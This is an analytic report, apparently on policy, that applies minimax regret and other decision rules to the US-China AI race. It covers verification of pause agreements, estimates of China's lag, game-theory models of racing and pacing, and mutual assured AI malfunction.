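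None of this work estimates the probability that an opportunist would stay honest. Nuclear inspection offers a rough comparison. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international safeguards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. A 36 percent chance deterred the opportunist in the example, so AI inspectors could fall far short of the nuclear standard and still deter. But AI may be harder to inspect. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so often identical. Military and civilian nuclear facilities are easier to tell apart, so inspectors can work without seeing the rest of a country's economy and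 armed forces.

For the same reason, the two political scientists expect verification to intrude on military and commercial secrets, which would raise its cost above 5 points. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*, however, that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing those secrets. A cost above 10 would change the recommendation, and a government that had to open its military data centres to a rival's inspectors might well put the cost that high.

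False alarms have received much less study. The figures in *How to Catch a GPU* suggest that the problem grows as inspectors look for smaller sites. The paper cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and of 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. A test that wrongly flagged one innocent site in a hundred would produce about 3 to 13 false leads at the higher threshold and 100 to 300 at the lower one. Inspectors can visit a flagged site and clear it, so a false lead need not break the agreement. The 10 percent limit applies to alarms that survive the visit, or that a government acts on before inspectors can visit. The limit covers the whole life of the agreement, so over ten years it allows a risk of about 1 percent a year.

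### How late a late start would be

How much a government loses by delaying depends first on how far ahead it was. Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones.

| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | 6.5 months |
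| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The long-run average comes from Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and runs to the end of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks that included unpublished ones, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched models released only two months earlier. Published tests can understate the gap if developers have prepared for them, so CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide, although CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments.

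The British institute found the gap narrowing. According to NDTV, it put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October a difference of only 3 percent on the LiveBench test, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A percentage difference in scores can't be converted to months without knowing how fast the leader's scores are rising, and scores bunch together near the top of a test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was significantly below the newest American ones at cyberattack tasks.

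By late November the trend may have reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The article predicts that these will widen the gap to as much as nine months.

We can judge the 20-point switching value by converting it to months. In the base table, a government slightly ahead of a determined racer has a 60 percent chance of winning. If that chance reflects a lead of 6.5 months, then being 6.5 months behind should leave the government with about 40 percent, provided the two sides are otherwise equal. A fall from 60 to 40 then corresponds to losing 13 months, twice the lead. By the same reasoning, the 15 points in the base table correspond to about ten months. The switching value would be eight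 months with a four-month lead and eighteen with a nine-month lead.

Two facts suggest that a month's delay would harm the United States less than this. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and could use it to catch up. China's progress also depends partly on following the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers can learn from American models, research and methods a few months after they appear, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't. If the United States stopped, China would have no new American work to learn from, and might take much longer than six months to draw level.

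If AI began to do most AI research, restarting a few months late might leave one side much further behind than it would now, and that side might never catch up. Benchmark results up to 2026 can't settle this, because both countries still relied mainly on human researchers during that period.

The delay is harder to estimate than the lead. It includes the time it takes for inspectors to notice that the rival is racing, for the government to decide what to do, and for its own programme to return to full speed. Published work gives no reliable figure for any of these. Harack and colleagues list the lag between an activity and its verification among the terms that states would have to negotiate, because a state may accept inspection of sensitive work only some time after the work has finished. A six-month lag, agreed for good security reasons, would use up nearly half of the thirteen months.

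Nobody appears to have measured how long a paused national programme would take to restart, and the answer would depend heavily on the terms of the pause. If data centres stayed open for permitted uses, with monitoring, operators could presumably resume training within weeks. Restarting would take longer under the strictest regime that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, which would switch off any hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Researchers might also have left. Frelinger and Mueller want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options whatever course the race takes, and a government could do this on a small scale by keeping its engineers and power supplies in place during a pause. But a government that can restart quickly can also cheat quickly, and the rival will ask for the same terms.

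### Whether a lead buys safety

The entente's 75 percent assumes that the coalition slows down enough to remove a quarter of the danger. No coalition of states appears yet to have built a lead in AI and then slowed its own development for safety, so the evidence is about what individual governments and companies do when they are ahead.

In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts this with a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which users thought matched some capabilities of an earlier Anthropic model. The delay shows that a government hostile to regulation will sometimes accept a slower release, but it was an improvised response to two products. A coalition would need a plan to slow down that it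 would keep to even after learning that a rival was catching up.

Delaying a release is also one of the less useful ways to use a lead. ChinaTalk calculates that if American companies held models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might not change. But the companies would keep building more capable models, and a model can escape control before its release. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would slow the growth of capabilities directly. ChinaTalk expects those limits to use up a substantial part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

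The size of the lead also limits the entente strategy. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, but the lead has averaged seven months since 2023. Even a coalition that used its whole lead would usually gain less than a year, and it would then have no lead left to protect it against a determined racer. The base table subtracts only 5 points for the part of the lead that the coalition uses. A supporter of the entente who wants to put s below 69 percent should probably reduce its payoffs too, unless she expects the rival to slow down once it has no leader to follow.

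Political pressure favours spending less. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the RAND collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI improves. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that a faster, more open race might make the two countries less likely to misjudge each other. That would reduce the danger of war, which c does not include. This evidence makes a share between 75 and 100 percent easier to defend than one below 69 percent, but none of it measures the share.

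The value of mutual restraint also depends partly on the lead. Under an agreement that sets one ceiling for both countries, the follower catches up once it reaches the ceiling, which for China might take six months or a little more. If the agreement slows both countries in proportion, the United States stays ahead. An official who shares Sacks's view that every month counts would value the common ceiling well below 55, while one who thinks an unsafe lead is worth little might put it at 70. No measurement could settle their disagreement, and few people could say with confidence whether mutual restraint is worth as much to them as a 60 percent chance of a clean win or only a 55 percent chance.

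### Deciding whether a recommendation is robust

An official can test a recommendation by writing down the range of values that she and her critics consider plausible for each assumption, then working out each assumption's switching value. She should call the recommendation robust only if no switching value falls inside its assumption's range. She should set the ranges first because, once she knows a switching value, it is easy to find reasons for a range that just excludes it.

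The ranges in the next table are this report's estimates, based on the evidence above, for an agreement signed after several years of work on verification. The ranges for false alarms and mutual restraint are little more than guesses.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Switching value at c = 40 | Switching value at c = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection keeps an opportunist honest | 60–95% | 92% | None in the range |
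| False alarms break the agreement | 2–20% | 10% | 44% |
| Cost of a late start | 10–25 points | 20 | 40 |
| Entente's share of the race risk | 60–100% | 69% | 59% |
| Worth of mutual restraint | 45–70 points | 55 | 35 |

At c = 40, every switching value lies inside its range, so the recommendation of conditional restraint isn't robust. The official can still report that conditional restraint is the better choice if inspection works and that the entente is better if it doesn't. She can also use the ranges to see where more information would help. Engineers could narrow the range for inspection by building and testing equipment, and exercises could show how long a restart takes, but research is unlikely to narrow the range for mutual restraint much.

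At c = 80, none of the switching values falls inside its range, though the entente's share is only one percentage point outside. Inspection matters less there because the entente has a regret of 45 against a cooperative rival, however many opportunists cheat undetected. Conditional restraint's largest regret is 30. No single assumption changes the choice within its range, but two changed together can. If the entente ran 60 percent of the race risk and inspection worked 95 percent of the time, the entente's largest regret would be about 39 and conditional restraint's would be 42. An official with margins this thin should also test the assumptions in pairs, starting with any two that the same mistake could shift in the same direction.

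## Regret tables derived from published models of the AI race

The payoffs in the base table are illustrative, so this section checks whether payoffs from published models of the AI race lead to similar advice. Several of these models contain a small grid of payoffs. Game theorists use the grids to find outcomes that are stable when both sides reason about each other, but a regret table needs only one side's payoffs. All the regrets and regret thresholds below are this reference's own calculations.

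The earliest formal model dates from 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied teams that each decide how much safety to give up for speed. According to Roussel, they showed that teams which know too much about each other's progress may skimp on safety and make a disaster more likely. Unlike the later models, theirs capped the harm of a disaster at the value of winning, which leaves a team little reason to hold back.

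### A baseline pace or an accelerated one

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risk. Both choose once, at the same time, and exactly one will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops it with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which corresponds to the race-risk cost in the base table.

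A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain, before subtracting c, is

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, g is 0.25 × 80 = 20, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Payoffs | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerated | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is below 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 60 − c, less than the 60 each would get if both kept to the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 20, each country does best by matching the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes possible above this threshold if the countries can coordinate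 on it from the start.

A government that doesn't know what its rival will choose slows down only at a higher c. Once c passes 20, accelerating against a baseline rival has a regret of c − 20. Staying at baseline against an accelerating rival has a regret of 20 however large c is, because both countries incur c when the rival accelerates, whatever the government does. The two regrets are equal at c = 40, or c = 2g in general.

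| Regrets at c = 30 | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Accelerated | 10 | 0 | **10** |

When c is between 20 and 40, an agreement to stay at the baseline pace would be stable, but a government unsure what its rival would do would minimise its largest regret by accelerating. A government willing to use probabilities would hold back only if it thought the probability of its rival holding back was above g/c. That threshold is two thirds at c = 30 and one fifth at c = 100.

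### Winning, losing and doom

A simpler game, from online discussion of the race, includes the probability of disaster directly in the payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses L, but with probability p the AI escapes control and both sides lose D. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI can cause a disaster.

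| Payoffs | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

Building is always the better reply to a rival that builds. Against a rival that pauses, it is better only while p, the risk of doom, is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when p reaches 10 percent. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses while both sides pause, so a government's fear of defeat can't make a mutual pause unstable.

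It does affect what the government should do when it is unsure of its rival, because a government that pauses alone will probably lose. Minimax regret switches from building to pausing at

p = (3W + L)/(3W + L + 2D)

If losing is as bad as winning is good, this simplifies to 2W/(2W + D).

| Cost of losing, with D = 9W | A mutual pause is stable above | Minimax regret pauses above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% |
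| As bad as winning is good | 10% | 18% |
| Three times as bad | 10% | 25% |
| As bad as doom | 10% | 40% |

Two officials can therefore agree that a treaty would hold at a risk of 15 percent and still disagree about whether to slow down before they have one.

Applying the base table's scale to the online game gives similar results. Relative to mutual restraint, which is worth 60, a clean win gains 40, a clean loss costs 60 points and a loss of control costs 410. A mutual pause is then stable above about 9 percent, and minimax regret favors pausing above 18 percent. In the base table, minimax regret switches to conditional restraint at only 7.5 percent. Much of the difference is because the online game has no conditional strategy, so a government that pauses cannot change course when it sees the rival building.

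### Racing towards an uncertain technology

Roussel adds technological uncertainty, measured by σ, about how much capability superintelligence requires. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. A state that pauses may still win eventually, and if it does, its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1 (winner takes everything). Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

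For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 82 percent. The racer's win is safe 85 percent of the time, so the safe part of its payoff is 0.818 × 0.85, or 0.695. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.818 × 0.15, about 12.3 percent. The other cells follow the same way.

| Expected utility | Rival pauses | Rival races |
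|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival once C exceeds about 1.6, but it is the best reply to a racing rival only once C exceeds about 8.9. Roussel calls the range between these values a world of trust, in which both states would rather pause together but each fears pausing alone. The minimax regret choice changes from racing to pausing within this range, at a C of about 2.9, where either mistake carries a regret of about 0.16, roughly a sixth of the value of a safe win.

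Roussel also considers a less certain technology and a smaller prize. Both make a pause easier to agree on and lower the regret threshold.

| Setting | Pausing is best against a pausing rival above | Minimax regret pauses above | Pausing is best against a racing rival above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.9 |

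Greater uncertainty helps because it makes a sprint less likely to decide the race. Doubling the estimate of σ more than halves the regret threshold, and nobody knows how to measure σ.

The base table places a loss of control 350 points below a clean loss, on a scale where a clean win is worth 100. In Roussel's units, C is therefore 3.5, which is enough for a pause in all three settings. The first case would be much closer if racers accepted the base table's 10 percent risk instead of 15 percent, because the threshold would rise from 2.9 to 3.4.

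The states may also be unevenly matched. Suppose one would win 60 percent of the time when both make the same choice, as in the base table's race against a determined racer. Under minimax regret, the leader then pauses when C is above 2.4, and the follower pauses when C is above 3.4. With odds of 73 to 27, the thresholds are 1.5 and 3.9. The leader has less to gain from cutting corners because it will probably win anyway. At those odds and a C of 3.5, the leader pauses and the follower races, even though both use the same rule and agree about the danger. Roussel finds a similar outcome with a different method and calls it subversion.

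### Equal weights and risk dominance

In a table with two strategies and two columns, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as maximizing expected payoff with equal probability on each column. Let a be the payoff from racing minus the payoff from pausing if the rival pauses, and b the same difference if the rival races. If a and b have the same sign, one strategy is better in both columns and is therefore the choice under both rules.

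In a coordination game, a is negative and b is positive. The largest regret is −a for racing, when the rival pauses, and b for pausing, when the rival races. Under minimax regret, an official races if −a is less than b, so that a + b is positive. An official who gave each column a probability of one half would race under the same condition, because racing would be better by (a + b)/2 on average.

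In these small tables, officials who use minimax regret to avoid guessing the rival's choice are therefore acting as if the rival were equally likely to choose either option. The equivalence doesn't carry over to bigger tables, as the dike example showed.

The result also connects minimax regret with risk dominance, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced as a way to choose between equilibria. In a symmetric coordination game with two strategies, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better reply to a rival who is equally likely to play either one. Minimax regret always selects that strategy. In the stag hunt, the usual example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner may go after a hare.

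When c is between 20 and 40 in the game that Abraham and colleagues describe, both countries prefer the baseline outcome, but mutual acceleration is risk-dominant. People who call the AI race a coordination game are often right, but too optimistic about what follows from it. Even if neither government would have a reason to break a stable agreement, a government that is unsure of its rival may not have enough reason to hold back first.

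The regret threshold in Abraham and colleagues' example does not depend on the disputed risk of a one-sided race. Suppose such a race lowers both countries' payoffs by a share k of c. Accelerating then beats the baseline by 20 − kc against a baseline rival and by 20 − (1 − k)c against an accelerating one. The sum a + b is 40 − c for any k, so the threshold stays at c = 40.

Changing k does change the game. If k is one half, both advantages disappear at c = 40. Below 40, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 40, the baseline pace is better whatever the rival does, so the countries no longer need to trust each other. Roussel's regret threshold for evenly matched states doesn't depend on the one-sided risk either, because the two entries of 0.123C cancel in the sum.

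The online game assumes that only the first AI can cause a disaster. If each project instead had its own independent chance of causing one, joining a rival's race would add considerably to the risk. With D = 9W and losing as bad as winning is good, minimax regret would then switch to pausing at a risk of 10.5 percent per project instead of 18. Two such projects carry a combined risk of about 20 percent, which is close to the original 18. An official who has limited time to question experts should therefore ask about the danger when both sides race.

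### When the rival can respond

The columns in all of these tables are the rival's actions, so each table includes the cell that the base table excludes, in which the government races while the rival keeps holding back. That cell makes sense in a model where both sides choose once and simultaneously, but a national AI programme takes years, and a rival would probably notice it.

The same payoffs can go into a table whose columns are types of rival. In Abraham and colleagues' example, accelerating against a cooperative rival yields 60 − c instead of 80 − c, because the rival then accelerates too.

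| Payoffs | Cooperative | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerated | 60 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating has a regret of c now against a cooperative rival, and staying at baseline still has a regret of 20 against a determined racer, so minimax regret switches at c = 20 instead of 40. An opportunist would behave like the determined racer in this table because there are no inspectors to deter it.

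| Model and unit of danger | A mutual slowdown is stable above | Regret threshold, actions as columns | Regret threshold, types as columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, shared cost | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Online game with D = 9W and L = W, risk of doom | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Roussel with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, harm | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Roussel's threshold is even lower than the level at which a mutual pause is stable in the one-shot game. At a C of 1.2, for example, a state would gain by racing while its rival stayed paused, but lose if the rival then raced too.

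Most of the difference between the two kinds of column comes from different assumptions about how quickly each side can detect and respond to a change of pace. The higher threshold applies if the government could finish before its rival noticed, because the rival's action would then be fixed. The lower one applies if the rival would notice early and catch up. A one-shot model can't include these reaction times.

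### Pacing over time

Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with a fixed probability, and until it does both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. The countries can sustain an agreement by practising conditional restraint, in which neither returns to the baseline pace once either has accelerated.

Suppose the smaller returns are the same at either pace. The agreement then holds if c exceeds g multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives in the round when one side cheats. If that probability is 10 percent and g is 20, c has to exceed only 2, compared with 20 in the one-shot game, because a cheat has only one round to benefit before the other side responds. If the rounds are so long that AGI will almost certainly arrive before anyone responds, the threshold returns to about 20. The threshold also rises if acceleration immediately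 brings in more revenue, as it presumably would for a company selling AI. With the 10 percent probability, each extra point the cheat earns in that round raises the threshold by 0.9.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games in which they can sabotage each other. In the one-shot version, cooperation would bring the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, sudden "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

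In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while the level of AI that safety research can handle rises at a fixed rate. A firm that paces keeps its AI at that level and runs no risk. They find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a leader would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at any level of danger.

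In one example, safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development, and the middle range runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. If safety research advanced at nine tenths of top speed, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research helps because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

The regret table below covers the first case, where the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Payoffs are discounted profits, scaled so that permanent mutual pacing is worth 100.

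| Payoffs | Rival paces as long as we do | Rival always races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 86 | 86 | 14 |
| Pace whatever happens | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| Pace until the rival races | 100 | 86 | **0** |

If only the two unconditional strategies were available, the choice would be racing. The conditional strategy has zero regret because each firm sees the other's speed immediately and can match it without loss, unlike the government in the base table.

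Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm deploys a new model after a fixed lag and can hide it until then. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, with limits on how fast the danger can grow, mutual pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Below that range, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above it, pacing can survive any lag.

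In the example, mutual pacing can survive until the lag is long enough for a cheat to raise its profits to about 84 percent above those of a firm that kept pacing. Under minimax regret, the choice switches from conditional pacing to racing at a much shorter lag, one that allows an increase of only about 14 percent. The equilibrium calculation considers only whether a rival that expects pacing would be tempted to cheat. The regret table also covers a rival that will race in any case, against which the government loses ground throughout the lag. Inspection that makes an agreement stable may therefore fall far short of what would persuade a government unsure of its rival to rely on it.

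Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment, as Amodei proposes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreement between two states with regular public reviews, where monitoring must deter the states from making secret advances that would benefit them later. A government could likewise recalculate its regret table at each review, using new estimates of the lead, the danger and the quality of inspection.

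Two-player models also leave out the number of laboratories. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These levels depend heavily on the calibration, which assumes that three racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, so the direction of the effect is more credible than the levels themselves. A race between the United States and China is also a race among several companies in each country, so an estimate of c based on two careful national projects would probably be too low.

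### Whether the size of the disaster matters

The boldest claim in this literature is Tan's, that the harm of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. Let V be the prize, π the probability that the AI is safe, I the cost of the investment and D the harm of a disaster. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader's advantage over the follower is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. Each side therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π, even if deployment has a negative expected value. Tan calls the range of prizes where both conditions hold the "suicide region", and it grows as D grows. With a prize of 50, a 90 percent chance of safety and an investment of 5, the leader's payoff is 40 points higher than the follower's at any value of D, but the leader's own expected payoff is negative when D exceeds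 400.

The algebra is correct. The harm cancels in the same way when we compare racing with conditional restraint in the determined-racer column of the base table, and when we compare the two paces in Abraham and colleagues' game if the rival accelerates.

The cancellation holds only if waiting leaves the danger unchanged. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses sometimes still wins, and it wins safely. If the harm is large enough, pausing is therefore the better reply even to a rival that races.

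The rival in Tan's model will deploy if the government doesn't. We can add a second column for a rival that waits as long as the government waits, with a payoff of 0 if nobody deploys. The payoffs below use the same prize, safety and investment as before.

| Payoffs | Rival waits if we wait | Rival deploys if we wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 40 − D/10 | 40 − D/10 |
| Wait | 0 | −D/10 |

Waiting has a regret of 40 in the second column for any D. Deploying has a regret of D/10 − 40 in the first column once D passes 400. Deploying therefore has the smaller maximum regret at D = 600 (20 against 40), and waiting has the smaller at D = 1,000 (40 against 60). The preferred choice changes at D = 800, twice the harm at which the suicide region begins. So the size of the disaster affects the decision of a government that thinks its rival might wait. Tan's conclusion holds for a government that is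 certain its rival will deploy, because that government considers only the second column.

Sharing the prize makes waiting more attractive, as Tan also argues. If the follower received a fifth of the prize, the minimax-regret choice would switch to waiting at D = 530 instead of 800. An entente that offers its rival benefits has a similar effect on the rival's choice, provided the rival believes the offer.

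A government's belief that it is safer than its rival has the opposite effect. Tan calls the extra incentive to deploy first the "saviour premium". Suppose a government puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent if it deploys and 15 percent if its rival does. At D = 600, the advantage of deploying first over following rises from 40 points to 70, and it keeps growing as D increases. In the two-column table, the harm at which minimax regret switches to waiting doubles from 800 to 1,600. If both governments believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and a greater fear of disaster gives each a stronger reason to deploy first.

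## Whether minimax regret is the right rule

Every recommendation so far depends on minimax regret as well as on the payoffs, and an official could accept the payoffs but reject the rule. She can see how much the recommendations depend on the rule by applying other rules to the same table. The calculations below are this reference's own and use the illustrative base table with c set to 40.

### What other rules recommend

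| At c = 40 | Worst payoff | Average payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Unconditional restraint | −10 | 13.3 | 65 |
| Conditional restraint | 5 | **38.3** | **20** |
| Entente | **25** | 33.3 | 25 |

The worst-case rule (maximin) picks the entente, which never yields less than 25. Weighting the three rival types equally leads to conditional restraint, as minimax regret does.

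Each of the four strategies has its worst payoff against a determined racer, although unconditional restraint does equally badly against an opportunist. An official who follows the worst-case rule therefore chooses as if she were certain that the rival is a determined racer, and ignores the payoffs in the other two columns.

Equal weights require her to believe that the three types are equally likely, and the result depends on how the types are divided. Suppose an analyst splits the determined racer into two columns with the same payoffs, one for a race led by the rival's government and one for a race led by its companies. The average payoff falls to 30 for conditional restraint and to just over 31 for the entente, so the choice changes even though nobody has learned anything about the rival.

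If the official can assign probabilities to the rival's possible types, she can maximise the expected payoff. Conditional restraint beats the entente by 10 points against a cooperative rival and by 25 against an opportunist, but loses by 20 against a determined racer. If the first two types are equally likely, conditional restraint has the higher expected payoff unless the probability of a determined racer is above about 47 percent. That threshold rises to 56 percent if the only other possible type is an opportunist, and falls to 33 percent if it is a cooperative rival. Even if she couldn't defend an exact probability, she might be able to say whether it is above or below 47 percent. If she were about 90 percent sure that the rival was cooperative, and divided the rest equally between the other two types, she would maximise her expected payoff by choosing unconditional restraint, which minimax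 regret never selects from this table.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each strategy by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain that the weight on the best payoff is called the coefficient of optimism. In the base table, the entente scores highest when the coefficient is below two thirds, conditional restraint when it is between two thirds and three quarters, and unconditional restraint when it is higher. The official has to decide how optimistic she is, and a small difference in the coefficient can change which strategy the rule recommends.

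Minimax regret requires only that she consider each type possible and accept the differences between the payoffs in each column.

Mathematicians have tried to settle which rule is best by listing the properties a reasonable rule should have and checking which rules have them. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early example. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz had already characterised his own rule in this way, using axioms from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff. The equal-weights rule lacks one desirable property because duplicating a column can change its choice. The worst-case rule lacks another because its choice can change when the same amount is added to every entry in a column, as happened with the ladder manufacturer's payment. Minimax regret has both properties but lacks a third,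 described below. Nordbrock's *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974) lists eight desirable properties and notes that none of the common rules has them all.

The results also depend on which outcomes are possible. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out the worst-case rule only if the payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, the axioms allow a decision-maker to ignore the worse states. In the base table, every payoff against a determined racer is lower than every payoff against a cooperative rival. In a table with only those two columns, the axioms would therefore allow a government to ignore the determined racer, which few defence ministries would accept.

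### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Suppose officials add a fifth strategy, threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Its invented payoffs are 20 against a cooperative rival, 20 against an opportunist and 35 against a determined racer. The threat slows down the determined racer, but it spoils relations with rivals that would have kept an agreement.

| Regrets at c = 40 | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Largest regret |
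|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0 | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| Conditional restraint | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Entente | 15 | 25 | 10 | **25** |
| Threaten sabotage | 40 | 35 | 0 | 40 |

The threat's largest regret is 40, which makes it a poor choice under the rule, but adding it to the table changes the recommendation from conditional restraint to the entente. The threat raises the best payoff against a determined racer from 25 to 35, so every other strategy has 10 more points of regret in that column. Conditional restraint already had its largest regret there, which rises from 20 to 30. The entente had no regret there before, so it now has 10, and its largest regret is still 25, against an opportunist.

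Chernoff published this objection to minimax regret in 1954. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university exercise sheet, calls the principle Chernoff's condition: if you would choose an option from a list, you should still choose it after removing options you rejected. A government that follows minimax regret breaks this condition, because it picks the entente from the five strategies but switches to conditional restraint once sabotage is off the list.

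Comparing the strategies two at a time makes the result look stranger. Conditional restraint then has a lower maximum regret than each of the other four, including sabotage (30 against 35), but it no longer has the lowest once the table includes both the entente and sabotage.

Defenders of the rule can point out that most irrelevant options have no such effect. Renou and Schlag (2008), in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, explain that adding an option that isn't best in any state leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. The sabotage row affects the regrets only if its payoff against a determined racer is above 25, and it changes the choice only if that payoff is above 30. Anyone who wants to shift the recommendation by adding an absurd strategy must therefore also claim that it would work well against some rival.

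Renou and Schlag don't find the remaining dependence disturbing, because experiments suggest that people's choices between two options also depend on what else is available. This isn't a strong defence, since people in experiments also make mistakes. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, proposes using this dependence to identify ambiguity, meaning that the chooser has no settled probabilities. An official who maximised expected payoff with fixed probabilities would never switch between two options because a third became available.

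The best reply is probably that the sabotage row contains relevant information. If a threat would have been worth 35 against a determined racer, a government that chose conditional restraint gave up 30 points, and the four-row table understated its mistake. So the official should list every serious option before calculating anything. She can never be sure her list is complete, though, so the objection remains. In the base table, at least, deleting any one of the other rows doesn't change the choice of conditional restraint.

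### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The model is mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect a great power to do nothing about a rival's project, because the project threatens other states both if it escapes control and if it succeeds.

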